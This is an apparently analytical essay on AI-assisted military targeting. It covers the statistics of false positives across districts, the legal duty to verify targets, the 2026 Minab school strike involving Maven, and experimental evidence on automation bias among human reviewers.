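The aid has the same sensitivity and the same precision in both districts, but it is four times as likely to flag a civilian in the west. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows why:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

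With a precision of 50 per cent, the last bracket equals 1. The false-positive rate is then 0.8 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or 0.0081, in the east, and 0.8 × 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or 0.0333, in the west. If sensitivity and precision are each the same in both areas and the aid produces some false positives, the false-positive rate must be higher where fighters are more common.

The aid also works less well in the west, although its precision is the same in both districts. In the east it is 99 times as likely to flag a fighter as a civilian, but in the west only 24 times. A flagged person in the west is just as likely to be a fighter only because more fighters live there. If the aid worked as well in the west as in the east, with a false-positive rate of 0.8 per cent, it would flag about 780 civilians there, and its precision would be 80 per cent. Civilians in both districts would then be equally likely to be flagged,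 but a flagged person would be much more likely to be a fighter in the west than in the east.

A staff that can't improve the aid can raise the threshold in the west until the false-positive rate falls to 0.8 per cent. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the aid then finds about 2,430 fighters there instead of 3,200, and flags about 2,400 fewer civilians. The force misses one more fighter for about every three civilians it stops flagging. The staff could also equalise the rates by lowering the threshold in the east, but the aid would then flag another 2,500 civilians there and nobody would be safer. A force should therefore consider both the number of civilians at risk in each district and the gap between the districts' rates.

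The law doesn't clearly favour one measure of fairness. International humanitarian law prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination based on race, sex, religion or similar criteria. SIPRI reports that this rule certainly protects people in a force's power, such as prisoners, but that lawyers disagree about whether it also governs targeting. The duty to take precautions applies in either case. SIPRI argues that a force may violate that duty through negligence if it fails to take reasonable steps against a foreseeable bias.

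### How well the remedies work

Ray Acheson, director of the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, argued in an October 2025 UN talk, *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, that AI both reproduces and amplifies human bias. Scale is one reason to take this seriously, because a model's bias can affect every file in a city, not just those one analyst handles. But testing and retraining one model is easier than finding and correcting the prejudices of a hundred analysts, as long as testers have suitable data.

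Better training data can reduce some gaps. Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave one YOLOv12 model extra training on images of pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.25, hiding a person's left ankle raised the miss rate by 33 percentage points before this training and by 21 afterwards. But the model's overall miss rate at that threshold rose from 20 to 23 per cent. The results for cane users also suggest that more examples can't make a thin object easier to see.

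Developers may not know which city an aid will be used in, and SIPRI notes that many military systems start from general models that private companies have already trained. Collecting local data also expands surveillance of the people it is supposed to protect, because a force has to record more of a minority's life to represent that minority's dialect, family structures and religious customs. The same records could then help the force find targets.

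Another proposal is to remove sensitive attributes such as sex or ethnicity from the data. In the example of the 50,000 men and 50,000 women, removing sex cuts the number of civilian men flagged from 3,800 to 2,450 but raises the number of civilian women flagged from 370 to 2,500. Removal often has much less effect, because other data carries the same information. Even if phone records don't list ethnicity, the language of the calls, the caller's contacts and the neighbourhood can reveal it. Removing the attribute from every record also prevents testers from comparing error rates between groups. It is better to withhold the attribute from the model but keep it for testing.

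Such tests need many people whose status is known. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 0.8 and 3.3 per cent, testers need about 500 confirmed civilians in each group. If they divide a city by sex, three age bands and ten districts, they have 60 groups and need 30,000 confirmed civilians. Small groups are a problem even in peacetime. Li and colleagues had 20,115 pedestrians with age labels, but their dedicated night-time set included only 68 children. A miss rate measured on 68 children has a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points.

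In war, confirmed examples are scarcer still. Investigators often can't reach the site of a strike, and the dead may never be identified. Staff check people an aid flags far more often than people it doesn't. Some important events are also rare. SIPRI notes that datasets often have too few examples of people surrendering, and that the gestures differ between cultures. By the time testers have enough examples, residents may have fled and the front line may have moved.

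Testers can avoid part of this problem by running the aid on data from a similar city at peace, where almost everyone it flags is a false positive. They can compare false-positive rates by sex, age and district without deciding who is a fighter. The results will be least reliable for displaced people, because residents of a peaceful city haven't had to leave their homes, share phones or sleep in a school.

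## The duty to verify a target and the Minab school strike

Even a well-tested aid will be wrong about some of the people and buildings on a given day's list. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital. Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

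### How much checking is feasible?

The states that drafted the treaty discussed the word "feasible" at length. It usually means practicable or practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, which include delay, the need for extra staff, danger to the force's own troops, and the escape of real targets. No military disadvantage, however, can excuse a breach of the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects.

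In one of Wolf's examples, a more complex set of features would halve an aid's false positives but take longer to compute. If 200 of 1,000 marked people are civilians, the change would spare 100 of them. If only ten are civilians, it would spare five, which may not justify the delay. There is no fixed way to weigh lives against time, so two conscientious commanders could decide differently. But both would need to know roughly how often the aid is wrong, so Wolf makes measuring its errors the first precaution.

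Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. Article 52 applies the same presumption to homes, schools and other normally civilian places. If doubt remains after every feasible check, the force may not attack. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt, and Britain declared when it joined that the rule on persons covers only substantial doubt. Both rules depend on someone having a doubt, so a planner who finds a building listed as a barracks sees no reason to apply the presumption for schools.

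Courts judge a commander's decision by the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly expected a Soviet attack. The modern "reasonable commander" standard also requires that a sensible officer could have reached the same belief on that information. Britain and several other states have declared that the relevant information is information from all sources reasonably available to the commander. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which Wolf quotes, added that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. A commander could therefore hardly plead ignorance that resulted from a badly run system.

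The United States has not joined the Protocol, though it accepts many of these rules as customary law. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, reads the rule of distinction as objective, so an attack on a civilian object violates it whatever the attacker believed. The United States instead holds that an attacker complies with the rule if they reasonably believe, in good faith, that the target is lawful. On either view, an unreasonable belief doesn't make the attack lawful, but it may reduce the attacker's guilt.

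The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Since a revision in July 2023, it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This is close to the treaty rule for cases of doubt, but it doesn't specify how strong the information must be.

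### Wolf's three stages

Verification involves several decisions, and Wolf separates them so that one can ask what a force could have done about each.

Legal qualification is the decision about which people or objects are lawful targets. A force can make this decision for a single bridge or for a whole class, such as all active members of an armed group. Wolf sees few signs that states plan to hand it to software, and he asks for the same care as in any other attack. But whoever labels an aid's training data also makes part of the decision. Lavender's developers, for example, reportedly counted civil defence workers as operatives.

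Classification decides whether a particular person or object belongs to the class. The force first chooses a method, such as soldiers working alone or with an aid, and then the features to look for. Some features are the legal reason for the attack, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Others, such as a uniform, are proxies. The law permits an attack on soldiers because they belong to the armed forces, and a uniform is usually a very good sign that they do.

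Identification and location establish that the person or object at a given place is the one on the list. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform classifies and locates him at a glance. With aids such as Lavender and Where's Daddy?, classifying and locating become separate tasks that may use different data, so a force can do one well and the other badly.

| Stage | Question | Precautions Wolf proposes |
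|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which people or objects are lawful targets? | The usual legal care; if software helps, the same tests as for classification |
| Classification | Does this one belong to that class? | Measure false positives; choose a method and features that produce fewer; require a closer match; add a human check on something the aid has not used |
| Identification and location | Is this the one on the list, and is it here? | Measure false alerts; choose more reliable signs of identity; require a closer match; have people look for errors |

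Some legal writing applies the duty mainly to whether an object qualifies as a target. Wolf argues that it must cover every stage, and gives the example of a force that carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to attack from so high that they can't tell it from civilian factories nearby. If the duty ended with the legal analysis, careless identification would be lawful even though it could make that analysis useless.

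The human reviewer's job in this scheme is to catch the aid's false positives. Wolf calls the share that the reviewer catches the detection rate:

civilians left on the list = civilians wrongly marked × (1 − detection rate)

If a target list wrongly includes 100 civilians, a reviewer who detects 60 per cent of such errors leaves 40 civilians on it. That rate depends heavily on what the reviewer checks. Officers who used Lavender said that they checked only whether the target was a man. If five of the 100 civilians were women, that check would find at most five errors, however carefully the officer did it.

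### "A person approves every strike"

Militaries often answer criticism of these aids by pointing out that a person approves every strike. For that approval to meet the duty to verify, four premises have to be true:

1. The reviewer has information that is independent of the aid and its data.
2. The reviewer has enough time to examine it.
3. The reviewer is competent to judge it.
4. The reviewer has the authority to refuse.

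When many people review a target, it is easy to overestimate how independent their checks are. If five reviewers each miss one mistaken target in five, and each works from separate evidence, all five will miss the same mistake about once in 3,000 cases. But if they all rely on the same wrong database entry, the extra reviews do nothing to catch the error. According to Just Security, American doctrine requires targeting officers to use current data and intelligence from all sources, and forbids them from simply accepting a label they find in a database. This addresses the problem if officers follow the doctrine, but critics will want evidence that they do.

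Wolf notes that if reviewers spend longer on each proposal, the same staff gets through fewer of them, so a commander in a hurry has a reason to keep reviews short. One reply is that the law requires only what is feasible, and less is feasible in an emergency. That argument is persuasive when rockets are already in the air, but much less so when the attacker chose the pace, and Human Rights Watch rejects it as an excuse in such cases. A better reply is that staff can examine fixed sites months before a war, when they are not rushed.

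The complexity of an aid raises doubts about whether a reviewer is competent to check its output. Wolf considers it unlikely that a reviewer could retrace how an aid combined many proxies, especially in wartime. The reviewer can then only apply a plausibility test, looking at the target and some of the data and asking whether the target seems right. Fatigue, poor training and automation bias all weaken this test. But a reviewer doesn't always need to understand the aid. An imagery analyst who sees a playground can reject a target without knowing how the software ranked it, though the analyst does need to know which checks the software has not done.

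A reviewer may have the authority to reject a target but find it hard to use. Officers in Gaza described superiors who shouted for more targets, and a reviewer under such pressure may have only a suspicion that a high-scoring target is wrong. Defenders point out that commanders answer for what they approve, and that American forces have a lawyer in the targeting process at every level of command. This gives commanders and lawyers a reason to refuse, though a weaker one if honest mistakes are rarely punished.

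Even if all four premises hold, a final reviewer can remove a target from the list but can't fix the definition or the features that put it there. Israel's reply to the reporting on Lavender avoids this problem by appealing to the wider targeting process, in which it says staff verify targets as they would without the software. Testing that claim requires checking what the whole staff did in each case.

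### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which appears to be a reprint of Bloomberg's September investigation. It is based on interviews with officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry and with more than two dozen other people who described targeting procedures or gave background. None agreed to be named, and the inquiry's report is still secret.

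Minab is a city of 80,000 people in southern Iran, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. The school shared a block with buildings of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and had once been part of the base itself. Just Security dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had also had an online presence for years.

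At least one US intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database that planners use for targeting. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) kept listing the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, reportedly produced coordinates from that listing without checking it against current imagery.

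The listing was correct when the agency made it, so a test of the agency's original work would have found no error. Such records become less accurate with age because sites change use. If a hypothetical 1 per cent of listed sites passed from military to civilian use each year, about 10 in every 1,000 records would be wrong one year after their last check, and about 96 after ten years. Staff therefore need to know when someone last confirmed a target's use, as well as how the database lists it.

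In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and more than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this in several minutes. The officials were describing the work on lists, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent verifying the school site.

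Before the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams working to reduce civilian harm, which might have looked at the site more closely. The Biden administration had built up these teams after the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021. They mapped the civilians around a target, assessed whether any were present and developed less dangerous ways to attack. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that headcount across several teams fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

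No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews weren't mandatory, though they had become routine. It is uncertain whether one would have saved the school. With 1,000 targets, even the old team of ten would have had 100 each, and a reviewer who trusted the DIA's listing might not have checked further. But mapping the civilian surroundings of the base would have meant looking at the block, where a painted playground had been visible for years.

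According to the officials, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target. Maven did not provide this last safeguard, and the officials couldn't explain where the expectation came from. A reviewer who thinks the software has already checked a record's age has less reason to check it.

### The strike and its victims

The missiles hit during morning lessons, between about 10:00 and 10:45. Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while Just Security counts three impacts. Just Security reports that after the first missile hit, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and that the second missile then hit that room.

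Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 168. The officials behind the Bloomberg account gave a toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. Just Security reported at least 165 dead. Iranian state media reported 168, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story carried by Gulf News. EFE's November count of 156 comprises 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. EFE counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although early reports, including Just Security's, described a girls' school.

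A UN inquiry's figures fit the count of 156. The inquiry attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two strikes that day, and the Associated Press reported that 22 of them occurred at a sports complex in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The match isn't conclusive, because Reuters described the 22 as killed or injured.

### Testing the four premises at Minab

Officials described the usual multi-stage process for the site, in which doctrine gives roles to analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The process relied on one source for the decisive point. Independent information was available in commercial satellite images, on the internet and in the analyst's 2019 note, but as far as the published accounts show, none of it reached the people who approved the strike. Just Security observes that a lawyer who started from the DIA's listing would not have found the mistake either.

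The attackers can't easily blame a lack of time. They chose when to start the war, the building could not move, and images of the playground had existed for eight years. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each target with a recent image, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. A hurried staff may not have had 50 analysts free, but the administration's demand created the hurry, and Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as to the officer who approves it.

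Recognising the school would have taken little technical skill, but some staff did not correctly understand Maven's limits. Authority to refuse probably mattered less than the other premises, since a commander who believes the target is a naval building has no reason to refuse the strike. The exception is the civilian-harm team, which cannot object if planners leave it out.

The Minab strike shows that a person's approval is not enough to meet the duty to verify a target. It doesn't rule out that approval usually works, because more than 1,000 targets were attacked that day and nobody outside the military knows how many were mistakes. Showing that Minab was a rare failure would require an audit of the other targets, including those where a mistaken strike killed nobody and drew no press coverage.

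Just Security also raises the question of whether anyone could have reassessed the target after the first missile hit. The duty to take constant care continues after a strike is approved. If anyone could see the first impact and still had time to stop the remaining missiles, the law required a new check of the target. If planners had programmed all the missiles in advance with no chance to reassess, they had given up that precaution before the attack began. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

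### Was it the record, the staff or the software?

The preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to an outdated DIA record. Officials said at the time that an AI-assisted mapping system was unlikely to be the source of the error. On this account, some people failed to correct a database, others failed to check it, and the strike could have happened without AI. There is a precedent from 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it had relied on an outdated map.

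The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg blamed overreliance on AI, along with the old intelligence, the rushed planning and the cuts to civilian-harm staff. Just Security had earlier suggested how the software could have contributed without making the original mistake. If Maven took in the old listing and nobody verified it, the site's appearance among the system's recommendations may have made the listing look newly analysed.

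A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides.

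Palantir and the officials may both be right, about the contract and the staff respectively, because a product can work as specified while people mistakenly believe it does more. The company employs several former senior officers, some of whom have high-level security clearances and maintain the software inside Centcom's headquarters. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether anyone there knew of the mistaken expectation, though no public evidence shows that they did. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, so some automated checking was evidently possible.

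The outdated record is the better-established cause, because with a correct one the planners would have had no reason to treat the building as a naval facility. They would still have had the wrong record without Maven, and a slower process would have prevented the harm only if it had led somebody to open a recent image. The officials believe haste and reliance on the software contributed, but they haven't published evidence that would show how much.

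The UN inquiry gives another reason for the choice of target. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify this adequately. Bloomberg's sources described a misclassified naval facility on a list. Both accounts could be true if planners believed that a commander was in a building they already took for part of the base. If so, they had to verify both what the building was and where the commander was that morning. Correcting the database would have dealt only with the first. It might not have stopped the attack, but the planners would have had to weigh killing the commander against the harm to children in the school.

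### The UN finding and the unpublished Pentagon report

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022, conducted the inquiry. On 17 September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. In Wolf's terms, the missiles went to the right location for a target that the Americans had classified wrongly.

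The mission said the failure to update the intelligence and verify the building went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. A Just Security analysis published before details of the Pentagon's inquiry came out had reached a milder conclusion. It said that attacking a fixed site using data years out of date was hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible to verify the target. But it considered a war crime unlikely under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, because the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent. Dereliction of duty under American military law was, in its view, a more realistic basis for punishment, since that offense requires proof that someone neglected a known duty but not that they intended to hit a school.

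This disagreement is partly about law, as lawyers differ over whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and partly about who knew what. The 2019 note shows that one analyst had seen the change, which supports the claim that the United States as a state had the information. But prosecutors in a criminal court would have to prove that each officer who approved the strike knew of the risk, and the note doesn't establish that.

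The White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades". The State Department said the United States had withdrawn from the council and gave the findings no credibility, while the Pentagon declined to comment. Centcom had already denied striking Lamerd. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters.

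The United States has never publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. President Trump first blamed Iran. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, linked the impact to an American attack. In June Trump said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

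The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he submitted the findings, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. On 27 November, after the elections, EFE reported that the conclusions were still secret.

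The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the investigation's final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Negotiators were still working on the bill at the start of December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon still described the investigation as unfinished, and the clause does not require the Pentagon to publish the report.

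## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Wolf's formula for the number of civilians left on a target list depends on a detection rate, the share of an aid's false positives that human reviewers catch. No armed force appears to have published that rate. The available evidence is a few experiments, mostly on students and volunteers, and some well-documented accidents.

Researchers worry most about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. An analyst shows automation bias if she approves a building as a barracks because the software lists it as one, although the image shows a playground. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives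 the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training people only to distrust software could make such accidents more likely.

A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation makes what psychologists call an error of commission, for example by approving a strike on a shopkeeper whom the aid has marked as a fighter. A reviewer who fails to act because the software raised no alert makes an error of omission, for example by not asking whether anyone is in the stairwell beside a target when the detector drew no boxes there. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, and relying on the lack of a warning would also be an error of omission.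 Paro and Yirak report in *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account of the strike inaccurate. Checking an aid's list more carefully reduces errors of commission, but it doesn't reveal people the aid missed, such as children in the stairwell.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

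Each cadet answered first, then usually received a recommendation and could change the answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

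The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is more informative than the one above it, which includes rounds where the advice was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted the last row for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Its plausible range is 4 to 12 per cent for cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for the public. These figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake and had nothing to change.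 The share of right answers that people gave up must be higher.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and whether it was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right under both descriptions. Similarly, an officer who hears that an aid has "undergone extensive testing" learns little about how accurate it will be in one city if the tests took place in a different kind of city.

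The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds for both groups, but this is a doubtful measure of distrust. Cadets had 516 such rounds with an AI adviser, and the advice was right in about half of them. For all 229 reported cases of aversion to be distrust, cadets would have had to start with a wrong answer and keep it in nearly nine out of ten of the rounds where the advice was right. Since they had answered 77 per cent of the practice rounds correctly, the count almost certainly includes cadets who already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. It therefore can't support their finding that aversion was more common than automation bias.

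The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but they don't claim to have proved it. Differences in skill could also explain it. The public's practice scores were barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. The two surveys also took place three years apart, before and after ChatGPT became widely known, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

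The study's results are encouraging about training, but they are weaker evidence about commanders. The cadets were about 22 years old, had never approved a strike, and had no superior who wanted more targets. They also looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before they received any advice, whereas in a targeting cell the recommendation usually comes first. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, and its result for cadets rests on only 20 cases in which a cadet followed wrong AI advice.

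### When people can't check the advice

Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), covered 9,000 adults from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and from cities in China and Russia. People who knew the least about AI were somewhat averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a one-hour introduction to a new aid could leave them more trusting of it than no introduction would.

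Few of the 9,000 were experts, however. Kahn and colleagues report that only 25 answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The survey can show how the public treats advice about aircraft, but none of its participants faced being held responsible for an attack.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes feel higher by putting more than 500 volunteers through simulated drone missions. Volunteers saw a rapid series of images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer could then change the decision. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned the volunteers that it could be wrong.

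When the robot disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell substantially, from about 70 per cent towards the 50 per cent expected by chance. They also felt more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

This is a far higher rate than the 8 or 18 per cent in the aircraft experiment. Part of the difference arises because Holbrook's team counted only cases in which the robot disagreed. Another reason may be that the drone volunteers couldn't return to the marked images and had to rely on memory, whereas someone looking at an aircraft could check its wing tips against a guide. If that is right, access to evidence matters at least as much as a warning that the machine makes mistakes.

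The volunteers may have acted rationally, since they knew that their memory was poor and didn't know that the robot's advice was random. The experiment is a better guide to what might happen when someone has to decide from a brief look and can't look again. It doesn't show that commanders reverse most of their decisions when software disagrees, because a real commander can wait, consult a lawyer or ask an analyst to reopen the footage.

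Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a simpler military aid in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). A soldier points the device at someone, and it sends a signal that friendly troops' transponders answer. If an answer comes back, the person is a friend. If none comes, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder. Soldiers may wrongly read "unknown" as "enemy".

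In the experiment, 24 people decided whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, with and without the aid. The researchers varied how reliable the "unknown" reports were and told half of the participants the true reliability. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others. How much people relied on the reports was related to their trust in them but not to their beliefs about the aid's reliability, so having an estimate of that reliability may not be enough to guide how much a user relies on the aid.

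The study tested only 24 people, and split-second shooting differs from reviewing a target file. The researchers also knew the aid's true reliability because they had set it. A commander in a city can't get an equally dependable number, since precision changes with the base rate, the threshold and the neighbourhood. The result still supports telling reviewers an aid's error rate, if someone has measured it under similar conditions.

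### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known accidents of this kind involve the Patriot air-defence system. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly wasn't working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

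The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes of the Tornado's loss, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, the faulty identification equipment and the crew's training. Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised recognising threats more than spotting false alarms. A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reached a similar view of the training. It also noted that friendly flights had outnumbered enemy missiles by roughly 4,000 to one. With so few real threats, even a low rate of classification error could produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

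These cases show that trained soldiers with authority to hold fire can accept a false identification. They are weaker evidence about planned attacks on buildings, which staff may have days to review. They also don't separate automation bias from other causes, because the Tornado's crew might have survived if the battery had received a friendly signal, however much its operators trusted the system. In the F/A-18 case, the missile crew reportedly made its launchers ready while the system was in an automatic mode, which differs from an operator simply approving a target.

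### Reviewing 5,850 recommendations

The aid in the imaginary district of 100,000 adults recommended 5,850 people, of whom 900 were fighters and 4,950 were civilians. Suppose a reviewer checks every name and keeps 95 per cent of the fighters. The result then depends on how many civilians the reviewer rejects.

| | Fighters left | Civilians left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
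| Reviewer rejects 20% of civilians | 855 | 3,960 | 18% |
| Reviewer rejects 80% of civilians | 855 | 990 | 46% |

A review multiplies the odds that a listed person is a fighter by a simple ratio:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of fighters kept ÷ share of civilians kept)

The list starts with two fighters for every 11 civilians. Two reviewers each keep 95 per cent of the fighters, but the better one keeps 20 per cent of the civilians and the weaker one keeps 80 per cent. The better review multiplies the ratio of fighters to civilians by 4.75 and the weaker one by only 1.19, although both reviewers could truthfully report that they had examined every name. Even after the better review, more than half of the people on the list are civilians. For nine in ten to be fighters, the reviewer would have to reject 98 per cent of the civilians.

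At 20 seconds each, the review takes 32.5 hours, less than one person's working week. At 30 minutes each, it takes 2,925 hours, or nearly ten days for 30 analysts working ten hours a day. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's disputed account of reviewing Lavender's output. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early claims about reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. No experiment shows that 20 seconds leads to a rejection rate of 20 per cent or that 30 minutes leads to 80 per cent. But some checks, such as comparing a current image with an old one or looking for a second source, can't be done in 20 seconds.

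American forces have a similar staffing problem. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports, from an interview with Katrina Manson, that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Reviewing 5,000 targets for 30 minutes each would occupy 250 people for ten hours every day, while 20-second reviews would occupy three people for the same hours. "Process" may cover much less than a recommendation to attack, so these staffing figures show a possible demand for reviewers, not the size of an actual queue.

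In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), Centcom spokesman Captain Timothy Hawkins says that AI does the first screening of incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on verification. This helps only if the number of recommendations doesn't grow faster than the time freed for checking them.

### Better machines, less attentive reviewers

People tend to check a machine less when it is usually right. Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that participants made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, warns that problems of control in command can worsen as AI improves, because people who only monitor a display lose attention and may lose the skills they would need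 to take over.

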